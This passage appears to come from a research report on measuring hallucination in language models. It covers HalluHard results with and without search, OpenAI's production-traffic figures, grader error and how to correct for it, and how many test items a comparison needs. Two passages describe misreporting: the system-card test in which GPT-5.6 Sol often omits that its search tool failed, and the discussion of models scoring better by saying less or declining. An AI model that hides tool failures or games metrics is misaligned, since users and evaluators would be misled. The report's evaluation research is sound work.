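In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested search as a mitigation by comparing two models with and without it in text conversations. They assembled 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. They took 200 of the legal questions from Magesh and colleagues' earlier assessment of commercial legal research tools. After each opening question, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far.

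The tested model has to cite a source for every factual claim. A grader splits each answer into claims, searches for each claim's cited source and reads its full text, including PDF files. The grader then checks that the source exists as cited and supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

In one example, a model claims that a benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge and cites a real paper, but the paper requires answers that don't change over time. A grader that only checked whether the paper exists would have accepted the claim.

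To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions from each of the first three domains and checked up to five claims per answer. For programming, the grader judged the whole answer and failed it if it installed, imported or called something that doesn't exist. The table shows hallucination rates without and with search.

| Domain | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
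| Research papers | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average hallucination rate of all the configurations tested. But GPT-5.2's rate rose slightly with search on legal questions, as did Opus 4.5's on programming questions. Newer models have since replaced both, so the effect of search is more useful here than the exact rates.

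Without search, a model has to cite its sources from memory, and a true statement with a wrong citation counts as a hallucination. So the high rates without search don't mean that three-quarters or more of the models' statements about research were false. For the same reason, some of the benefit of search comes from better citations rather than more accurate facts.

### Invented references and unsupported claims

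Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference check failed on the questions about research papers. The last column below is the overall rate minus this failure rate. It shows the share of claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them.

| Model | Search | All hallucinated claims | Wrong or invented reference | Real reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Off | 75.3% | 28.1% | 47.2% |
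| GPT-5.2 Thinking | On | 52.6% | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 84.0% | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 29.6% | 7.0% | 22.6% |

Search removed most of the references to nonexistent sources for both models. This accounts for almost all of GPT-5.2's improvement, because the share of its claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them hardly changed. Search halved that share for Opus 4.5. A user who clicks on GPT-5.2's links will therefore nearly always find a real paper, but almost half the time it won't support the claim.

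The two models may differ partly because Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from the links they found. GPT-5.2 may therefore have found a paper without reading the relevant part. Better access to full texts could reduce this kind of error without changing the model.

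Fan and colleagues tested the grader by having two people check more than 120 claims from ten answers about research. The grader agreed with them on 97.0% of references and on 87.9% of judgements about whether the source supported the claim. The two people agreed with each other on 92.5% of the judgements about support. Grader errors at this rate could change the order of two similar models, but are unlikely to explain why Opus 4.5's share of unsupported claims halved.

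Fan and colleagues argue that checking a fixed number of claims per answer stops models from gaining an advantage by saying less. The method makes answers of different lengths easier to compare, but it doesn't measure coverage, so a model that makes only safe, general claims could still score well.

### Search in later turns

Search doesn't stop models from repeating their own earlier mistakes. On the legal, research and medical questions, hallucination rates rose in later turns, and models repeated between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references they had produced in their first answers. None of these errors had been planted in the conversation.

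In programming conversations, the hallucination rate fell from turn to turn. These conversations usually began with a broad request and narrowed to a specific function or bug, which gave the model fewer chances to invent code.

An assistant also has to recognise when it needs to search. In a separate test with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models often declined to answer questions about invented artworks and papers but tended to guess about real, obscure ones. They suggest that models guess about the obscure ones because they saw traces of them in training. If the same applies to the decision to search, a model might skip the search on the topics where it is most likely to be wrong.

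GPT-5 Thinking with search reaches 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions that Fan and colleagues consider nearly solved. But the newer GPT-5.2 Thinking, also with search, had an average hallucination rate of 38.2% on HalluHard. The form of the answer can't explain the whole difference, because HalluHard deliberately covers obscure topics. For instance, half of its research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations.

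### Errors in conversations that users reported

A company that runs an assistant can test its models on the questions people ask it. OpenAI has published several such measurements, most of which compare a new model with an older one. The models differ in many ways, so these results can't show which change reduced errors. None of the figures below is specific to images.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests for hallucination using ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. The test measures how often a model's response contains any error and how often it repeats the reported one. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures, especially at the fastest settings, which use the least reasoning. OpenAI kept this kind of test in its October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

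OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. Selecting conversations with reported errors can also favour a newer model. Suppose two models each get 5% of all questions wrong, but mostly different ones. The newer model would look far better on a collection of questions that the older one got wrong. If some of the reported errors came from GPT-5.6 Sol, this could explain part of Astra's advantage. The collection also leaves out errors that users didn't notice, so it probably underrepresents convincing hallucinations.

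In another test in the system card, the model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool doesn't work. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the broken tool in its final message ten times as often as Astra did. A user who doesn't know that the search failed may mistake an answer from memory for one based on current sources.

OpenAI changed the hallucination rates in its Astra launch post and then restored the original figures, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. The post first listed rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that day it listed 2% and 9.4%, and by the next evening the original figures were back. Astra's rate was 66% lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's in the original version and 79% lower in the changed one.

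OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the surrounding software and the run. A two-point change would be about half of a 4.2% rate. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, criticised the system card for giving hardly any details of the hallucination benchmark and omitting the number of test items. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate how much of a difference could be due to chance.

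Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's figures for an earlier release, GPT-5.5 Instant. Compared with GPT-5.3 Instant, it made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations with reported errors. The second reduction is about seven-tenths the size of the first, but the comparison is rough because OpenAI chose both sets and the second has the selection problem described above.

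### Factual benchmarks compared with ChatGPT traffic

Two tests may not give comparable results even when they both use realistic prompts. Aigazine reports OpenAI's results for GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5 Thinking on thousands of prompts designed to resemble ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of its claims wrong, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking. The share of responses with at least one major error was 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking.

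In OpenAI's original test of GPT-5 Thinking on ChatGPT traffic, however, 4.5% of its claims were incorrect and 4.8% of its responses had a major error. The rate of incorrect claims is about four times as high as in the later test, but the rate of responses with a major error is lower. Differences in the prompts, the grader or the way the grader splits answers into claims could explain this. Most of a fall from 4.5% to 0.8% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 would therefore come from a change in measurement.

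The choice of questions matters even more. GPT-5.2 Thinking's 0.8% is far below its rates on HalluHard, where between 36% and 53% of its claims about law, research and medicine were unsupported even with search. Most people probably ask about better-known things than those in HalluHard and don't require a citation for every claim, but using an assistant to research obscure case law is closer to what HalluHard tests.

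The GPT-5 results are the most useful for judging transfer, because OpenAI tested the same models on ChatGPT traffic and on two public benchmarks of long factual answers, LongFact and FActScore. The table averages the benchmarks' three sets of questions, using OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The traffic figures come from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

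| Model | Benchmarks, no browsing | Benchmarks, browsing | Incorrect claims, traffic | Responses with a major error, traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 2.1% | 0.8% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 5.1% | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 Main | 3.0% | – | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | – | 12.9% | 20.6% |

With browsing, GPT-5 Thinking's error rate on the benchmarks was 84% lower than that of o3, the older reasoning model. On traffic, its share of incorrect claims was 65% lower. By the measure introduced at the start, about three-quarters of the relative gain carried over:

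65% ÷ 84% ≈ 0.77

GPT-5 Thinking made 7.2 correct claims per response compared with o3's 7.7, so it didn't achieve this by saying much less. The result is better than most of the image mitigations achieved in conversation. But the benchmarks already required long answers, so moving to real use was a smaller change than moving from yes/no questions to descriptions. GPT-5 Thinking also differs from o3 by much more than any single mitigation.

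The error rates of these two models changed more than their ranking. With browsing, GPT-5 Thinking's error rate was more than five times as high on user traffic as on the benchmarks, and o3's was two and a half times as high. The benchmark rates would have greatly underestimated errors in ordinary use.

For other pairs of models, even the ranking was unreliable. Without browsing, GPT-4o's error rate on the benchmarks was a fifth of o3's, yet the two models did almost equally well on traffic. Browsing may explain some of this, because it was on for the traffic test and reduced o3's benchmark errors by more than half. GPT-5 Main's benchmark error rate without browsing was also close to GPT-5 Thinking's (3.0% compared with 2.1%), but GPT-5 Main made more than twice as many incorrect claims on traffic.

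## How to measure whether a gain transfers

Moving from a benchmark to conversation usually changes the grader as well as the task. A program can score POPE by matching one word, but in a conversation a person or a language model has to decide which statements are false. If the new grader makes different mistakes, a gain can seem to carry over when it didn't, or the reverse.

### How grader errors distort a comparison

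Suppose a grader flags a share *s* of the answers that contain a hallucination, and wrongly flags a share *f* of those that don't. It will then report this rate:

measured rate = true rate × s + (1 − true rate) × f

Suppose a mitigation lowers the true hallucination rate from 40% to 30% both on a benchmark and in conversation. The benchmark has a reliable answer key, so it shows the full relative cut of 25%. In conversation, the grader catches 60% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 20% of the others, so it reports a fall from 36% to 32%, a relative cut of 11%. The grader's errors make it seem that less than half of the gain carried over, when all of it did.

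Grader error can also make a useless mitigation appear to work. Suppose a mitigation leaves the true rate in conversation at 40% but makes the model's wording vaguer, so the grader catches only 60% of the hallucinated answers instead of 80%. If *f* is 5%, the measured rate falls from 35% to 27%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real comparison that went wrong in this way. Two language models graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions whose correct answers were known. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but one grader put it 12.7 points behind and the other 11.5 points behind. Both graders were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers were Gemma's. For the first grader, the difference between *s* and *f* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

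If people label a sample of answers, researchers can estimate *s* and *f* and reverse the formula:

true rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with a confidence interval. But the correction can make a comparison less accurate if the grader's errors differ between the two models. When Fiedler corrected both models with one shared set of labels, the first grader's estimate moved further from the truth, putting Gemma 33.0 points behind instead of 12.7.

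A safer method is to have people label some answers from each model and use the grader only to extend those labels to the rest. In the simplest version, if people find hallucinations in 30% of a sample, and the grader flags 24% of that sample and 26% of all the answers, the estimate is 30 + (26 − 24) = 32%. A weighted version got the direction right in the biology comparison with both graders, but it overestimated Gemma's lead, at about 14 points instead of the true 4.8.

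### How well graders agree with people

Li and colleagues checked the graders in CEDI, their simulated-user test, against human counts of hallucinations. The table gives the correlation for each tested model across 50 images. In this comparison, the scene-graph measure covers only content that the image doesn't support, because the annotators didn't mark omissions.

| Grader | InternVL3-8B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B with OPERA | Qwen3-VL-8B |
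|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIRi | −0.05 | +0.04 | −0.29 | −0.32 |
| Number of absent objects | +0.06 | +0.32 | −0.03 | −0.24 |
| MMHal | +0.27 | −0.02 | +0.20 | +0.33 |
| Scene-graph measure | +0.32 | +0.33 | +0.32 | +0.22 |

The scene-graph measure is the most consistent, but even a correlation of 0.33 explains only about 11% of the variation in people's counts. With 50 images, the 95% interval around 0.33 runs from about 0.06 to 0.56, and the interval around 0.22 includes zero.

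CHAIRi is also at a disadvantage in this comparison because it is a rate, while the human figure is a count, which tends to be higher for longer conversations. Counting the absent objects instead raised the correlation for LLaVA from 0.04 to 0.32. The scene-graph measure also adds up errors without dividing by length, so part of its advantage may come from tracking how much the model wrote. For Qwen3-VL, however, CHAIR correlated poorly even as a count. Li and colleagues attribute such failures to errors in attributes and relations, which CHAIR ignores.

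Repeating the grading shows only whether a grader is consistent. Over three runs, the full scene-graph distance varied by less than 1% of its average, while MMHal's average of 33.1% had a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The step that extracts facts from the model's replies was fairly accurate, with 210 of 231 extracted facts correct and 29 missed. A grader can extract facts accurately and score consistently, yet its scores can still agree only weakly with people's.

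An average over hundreds of images can still be useful when agreement on single images is weak, because random errors partly cancel out, but errors that favour one model remain in the average. The finding that only RLAIF-V consistently helped in CEDI's conversations relies on automatic scores, and people annotated conversations for only one of the four mitigations, OPERA.

The same problem exists for text models. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six sets of metrics on four datasets, using 37 language models and five decoding methods. Two of the datasets, Begin and HaluEval, had existing labels to compare the metrics with. Begin contains three collections of dialogue based on documents, and HaluEval contains dialogue and question answering. In the table, chance is about 0.5. The first two rows use a different score from the rest, so it is safer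 to compare along a row than down a column.

| Grader | Begin, three collections | HaluEval dialogue | HaluEval questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71–0.84 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue | 0.74–0.83 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Q², which asks and answers questions about the text | 0.56–0.76 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Similarity in meaning to the source | 0.43–0.70 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| UniEval consistency model | 0.43–0.65 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
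| Combination of the five | 0.65–0.96 | 0.42 | 0.93 |

Critic did well on Begin but no better than chance on HaluEval's dialogues, so a grader can fail to transfer even between two sets of conversations. Some graders also scored well without distinguishing good responses from bad. On two of the Begin collections, the consistency model and the similarity measure labelled every response a hallucination, and they were often right because most responses there were hallucinations. Similarly, a model that always answers yes gets half of POPE right.

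The metrics correlated weakly with each other, and conclusions about models changed with the metric. Only the GPT-4 grader consistently scored larger models higher. Gemma models often declined to answer, which lowered their similarity scores but raised their scores from Critic and GPT-4. A mitigation that makes a model decline more often could therefore look harmful or helpful depending on the metric.

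The "GPT-4" grader, which was actually GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now old, had the best average agreement. Its instructions also favoured short answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, an answer counted as a hallucination if it was fully consistent with the reference answers but contained more information. The 87.9% agreement in HalluHard's check of cited sources suggests that newer graders can do better, but that figure applies to one grader on one task.

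A grader for image descriptions also has to use the image. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested nine vision-language models as graders. In one test, they edited an image so that a false statement about it became true, and checked whether the grader changed its verdict. In another, they left the image alone and checked whether the grader scored a correct explanation above one with a planted visual error. On one small set of questions, Llama-3.2-Vision passed the second test every time but scored zero on the first. A grader that ignores the image couldn't pass the second test every time, so Llama-3.2-Vision probably failed the first because it misread the edited images.

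The second test is more useful for checking a grader before a study, because the grader will see unedited images in the study. Averaged over four sets of questions, Gemini-3.5-Flash preferred the correct explanation 87% of the time and GPT-4o 65%. A grader that ignored the image would score at most 50%. Two of the sets had only 16 and 22 items, so the averages are rough.

Human labels need checking too. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination in text. Of these, 27 didn't report how well the annotators agreed, and only 22 described any quality control. If two annotators often disagree about what counts as a hallucination, a low correlation between a grader and one of them may result from that disagreement rather than from the grader's errors.

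### Models that say less

Even a perfect grader can reward a model for saying less. Suppose two models each get 5% of their claims wrong, and one makes 4 claims per answer while the other makes 12. If the errors are independent, the share of answers with at least one error is:

4 claims: 1 − 0.95⁴ = 19%

12 claims: 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

The models are equally reliable per claim, but the second looks more than twice as bad when scored per answer. Using an error rate per claim solves the problem in this example, but not when a model's later claims are less reliable than its earlier ones, because a model that stops sooner then also has a lower error rate per claim.

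*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) measured how much this matters for four preference-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. All four mentioned fewer of the objects in the image than the base model. Lee therefore made the base model stop earlier by raising the score of its end-of-text token until the model mentioned the same share of objects as each trained version. This needs no training and gives the model no new information about the image.

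The next table shows the three versions with large gains. The base model's normal CHAIRi was 14.4%, and the last two columns are calculated from Lee's results.

| Trained version | CHAIRi | Base model stopped at the same coverage | Cut from the normal base model | Cut at equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 7.6% | 76% | 56% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 6.3% | 73% | 38% |
| CSR | 5.5% | 6.8% | 62% | 19% |

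Stopping early accounts for 61% of RLAIF-V's percentage-point gain, 77% of CHAIR-DPO's and 86% of CSR's. At equal coverage, RLAIF-V still has less than half the base model's error rate, so it does more than leave things out. CSR's remaining advantage could be chance in this set of images, though it was larger in a second set. The fourth version, HA-DPO, had a small gain and no clear advantage at equal coverage.

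Matching the number of words would have missed most of this. RLAIF-V's captions were slightly longer than the base model's (93 words compared with 90), but they named an average of 2.2 types of object instead of 3.2. When Lee matched length instead of coverage, stopping early accounted for none of RLAIF-V's gain and at most 22% of the other two gains. Making the trained models write more didn't restore the missing objects either, since at least 94% of the added mentions repeated objects already in the caption.

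The effect depends on the test. On AMBER, RLAIF-V's coverage fell by only 1.8 points, and stopping early accounted for 20% of its gain. On POPE, RLAIF-V was 3.4 to 5.6 points less accurate than the base model. When Lee shifted the base model's threshold so that it answered yes as rarely as RLAIF-V, the base model's accuracy fell to within 0.8 points of RLAIF-V's. A researcher who tested only on POPE would have rejected RLAIF-V, the only method that consistently reduced hallucination in CEDI's conversations.

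Lee studied one older base model and one prompt, but the trade-off isn't limited to preference training. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) compared six training-free methods on three vision-language models. Methods that lowered hallucination rates also lowered coverage or detail.

Declining to answer creates a similar problem. Suppose a base model answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong. One mitigation makes it decline 20 questions at random, and another makes it decline 20 questions, most of which it would have got wrong.

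| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70 | 30 | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| Declines at random | 56 | 24 | 20 | 24% | 30% |
| Declines when likely to be wrong | 64 | 16 | 20 | 16% | 20% |

Declining at random cuts wrong answers by a fifth, but the user also loses 14 correct answers, and the model is no better at predicting which of its answers are right. The second mitigation adds no knowledge either, but it makes the remaining answers more reliable. Both would look like gains in a paper that reports only the share of wrong answers, so readers need the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers to tell them apart.

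### Designing the test

A sound test uses the same base model and the same mitigated model in both settings. Published results often come from different models in each setting. For example, SENTINEL's best-known result on descriptions comes from LLaVA-1.5, but its result in conversation comes from Qwen2.5-VL. If the mitigation involved fine-tuning, the test also needs a base model with the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning, to separate the method's effect from that of the extra training.

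Tests of decoding methods need two controls, a greedy baseline and a sham version, such as random noise of the same size, because these controls matched or beat most contrastive methods in captioning. For preference training, a sham could use the same pairs of answers with the preferences shuffled. If the product samples its words, the researchers should test that setting as well, since users may not get the gain measured over greedy decoding.

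The researchers should then run the base model without the mitigation on the target test. If it gets nearly everything wrong, as LLaVA did in the middle turns of MM-Snowball, a useful mitigation may not change the score. The test is equally uninformative if the base model makes almost no errors.

For open-ended answers, the main comparison should be at equal coverage, using Lee's method or a similar one. Where that isn't practical, researchers can report coverage, length and the number of declined questions alongside the error rate. A length limit is a weaker control because a model can stay well below it, as happened with the method in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*.

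Finally, people should label a random sample of answers from both models in both settings, without knowing which model wrote them, because the grader's accuracy may differ across these four groups. If a group has 100 hallucinated answers and the grader catches 80 of them, its estimated catch rate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Samples this small are enough to identify a bad grader, but not to correct a small measured difference precisely.

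### How many answers the test needs

Suppose the researchers want to detect a fall in the hallucination rate from 30% to 25%. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance (the test's power) of finding the real one. For independent answers, the number needed from each model is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,250

The first two numbers are the normal-distribution values for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of answers needed.

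Answers in the same conversation aren't independent, because an image that is hard to read affects every turn and one error can lead to another. With six turns and a correlation of 0.3 between answers in the same conversation, the number grows by this factor:

1 + (6 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.5

Each model then needs about 3,120 answers, or 520 conversations. Treating answers from the same conversation as independent can badly overstate precision. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard error for a reading test with many questions about each passage was three times as large after allowing for the shared passages.

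An inaccurate grader increases the number of answers needed to detect a gain. If it catches 85% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 15% of the others, a fall in the hallucination rate from 30% to 25% is measured as a fall from 36% to 32.5%. Even if the grader has the same error rates on both models, detecting this smaller fall takes about 2,900 independent answers per model, instead of the 1,250 needed with a perfect grader.

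Researchers need far fewer questions if they give both models the same ones. Hard questions tend to be hard for both models, and comparing the results question by question removes that shared variation. If the correlation between the two models' results is 0.5, about 625 questions are enough to detect the fall from 30% to 25%.

Pairing the answers helps more when a mitigation changes few of them. Shin's image-removal method changed 54 of 2,400 POPE answers, correcting 38 and spoiling 16, which raised accuracy by 0.9 points. Treating the two runs as separate samples gives a margin of error of about 2.1 points, so the gain could easily be chance. Pairing them reduces the margin to about 0.6 points, so the gain is unlikely to be chance, although this calculation ignores that several questions share each photograph.

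When a model samples its words at random, collecting several answers to each question also helps detect smaller differences. In an example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. The calculation contains a small arithmetic error, and the example's assumptions give 12.9 and 6.8. Extra answers don't help with greedy decoding, which gives the same answer each time.

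CEDI's comparison of mitigations used 200 images, and we can also use these formulas to work out what a test of that size can show. The figures below assume a base rate of 30%, a correlation of 0.5 between the two models, and a correlation of 0.3 between turns.

| Design with 200 images | Smallest fall it can reliably detect |
|---|---|
| One answer per image, different images for each model | 12 points |
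| One answer per image, same images | 9 points |
| Six turns per image, same images | 6 points |

If both models answered once per image on the same images, the test would miss a real fall from 30% to 25% about two times in three. The table is only a guide, because CEDI's scores aren't yes/no outcomes and its simulated user asks each model somewhat different questions. But it suggests that the comparison could detect a large effect, such as RLAIF-V's effect on descriptions, and could miss a modest one. If the comparison finds little difference between a mitigated model and its base model, the mitigation could still have a small benefit or a small harm.

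Measuring how much of a gain carried over takes far more data than showing that some of it did. With 1,250 independent answers per model, a measured fall from 30% to 25% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the true fall could be between 1.5 and 8.5 points. If the relative cut on the benchmark was exactly 25%, the share that carried over could be from a fifth to slightly more than all of it. Halving that range would take four times as many answers.
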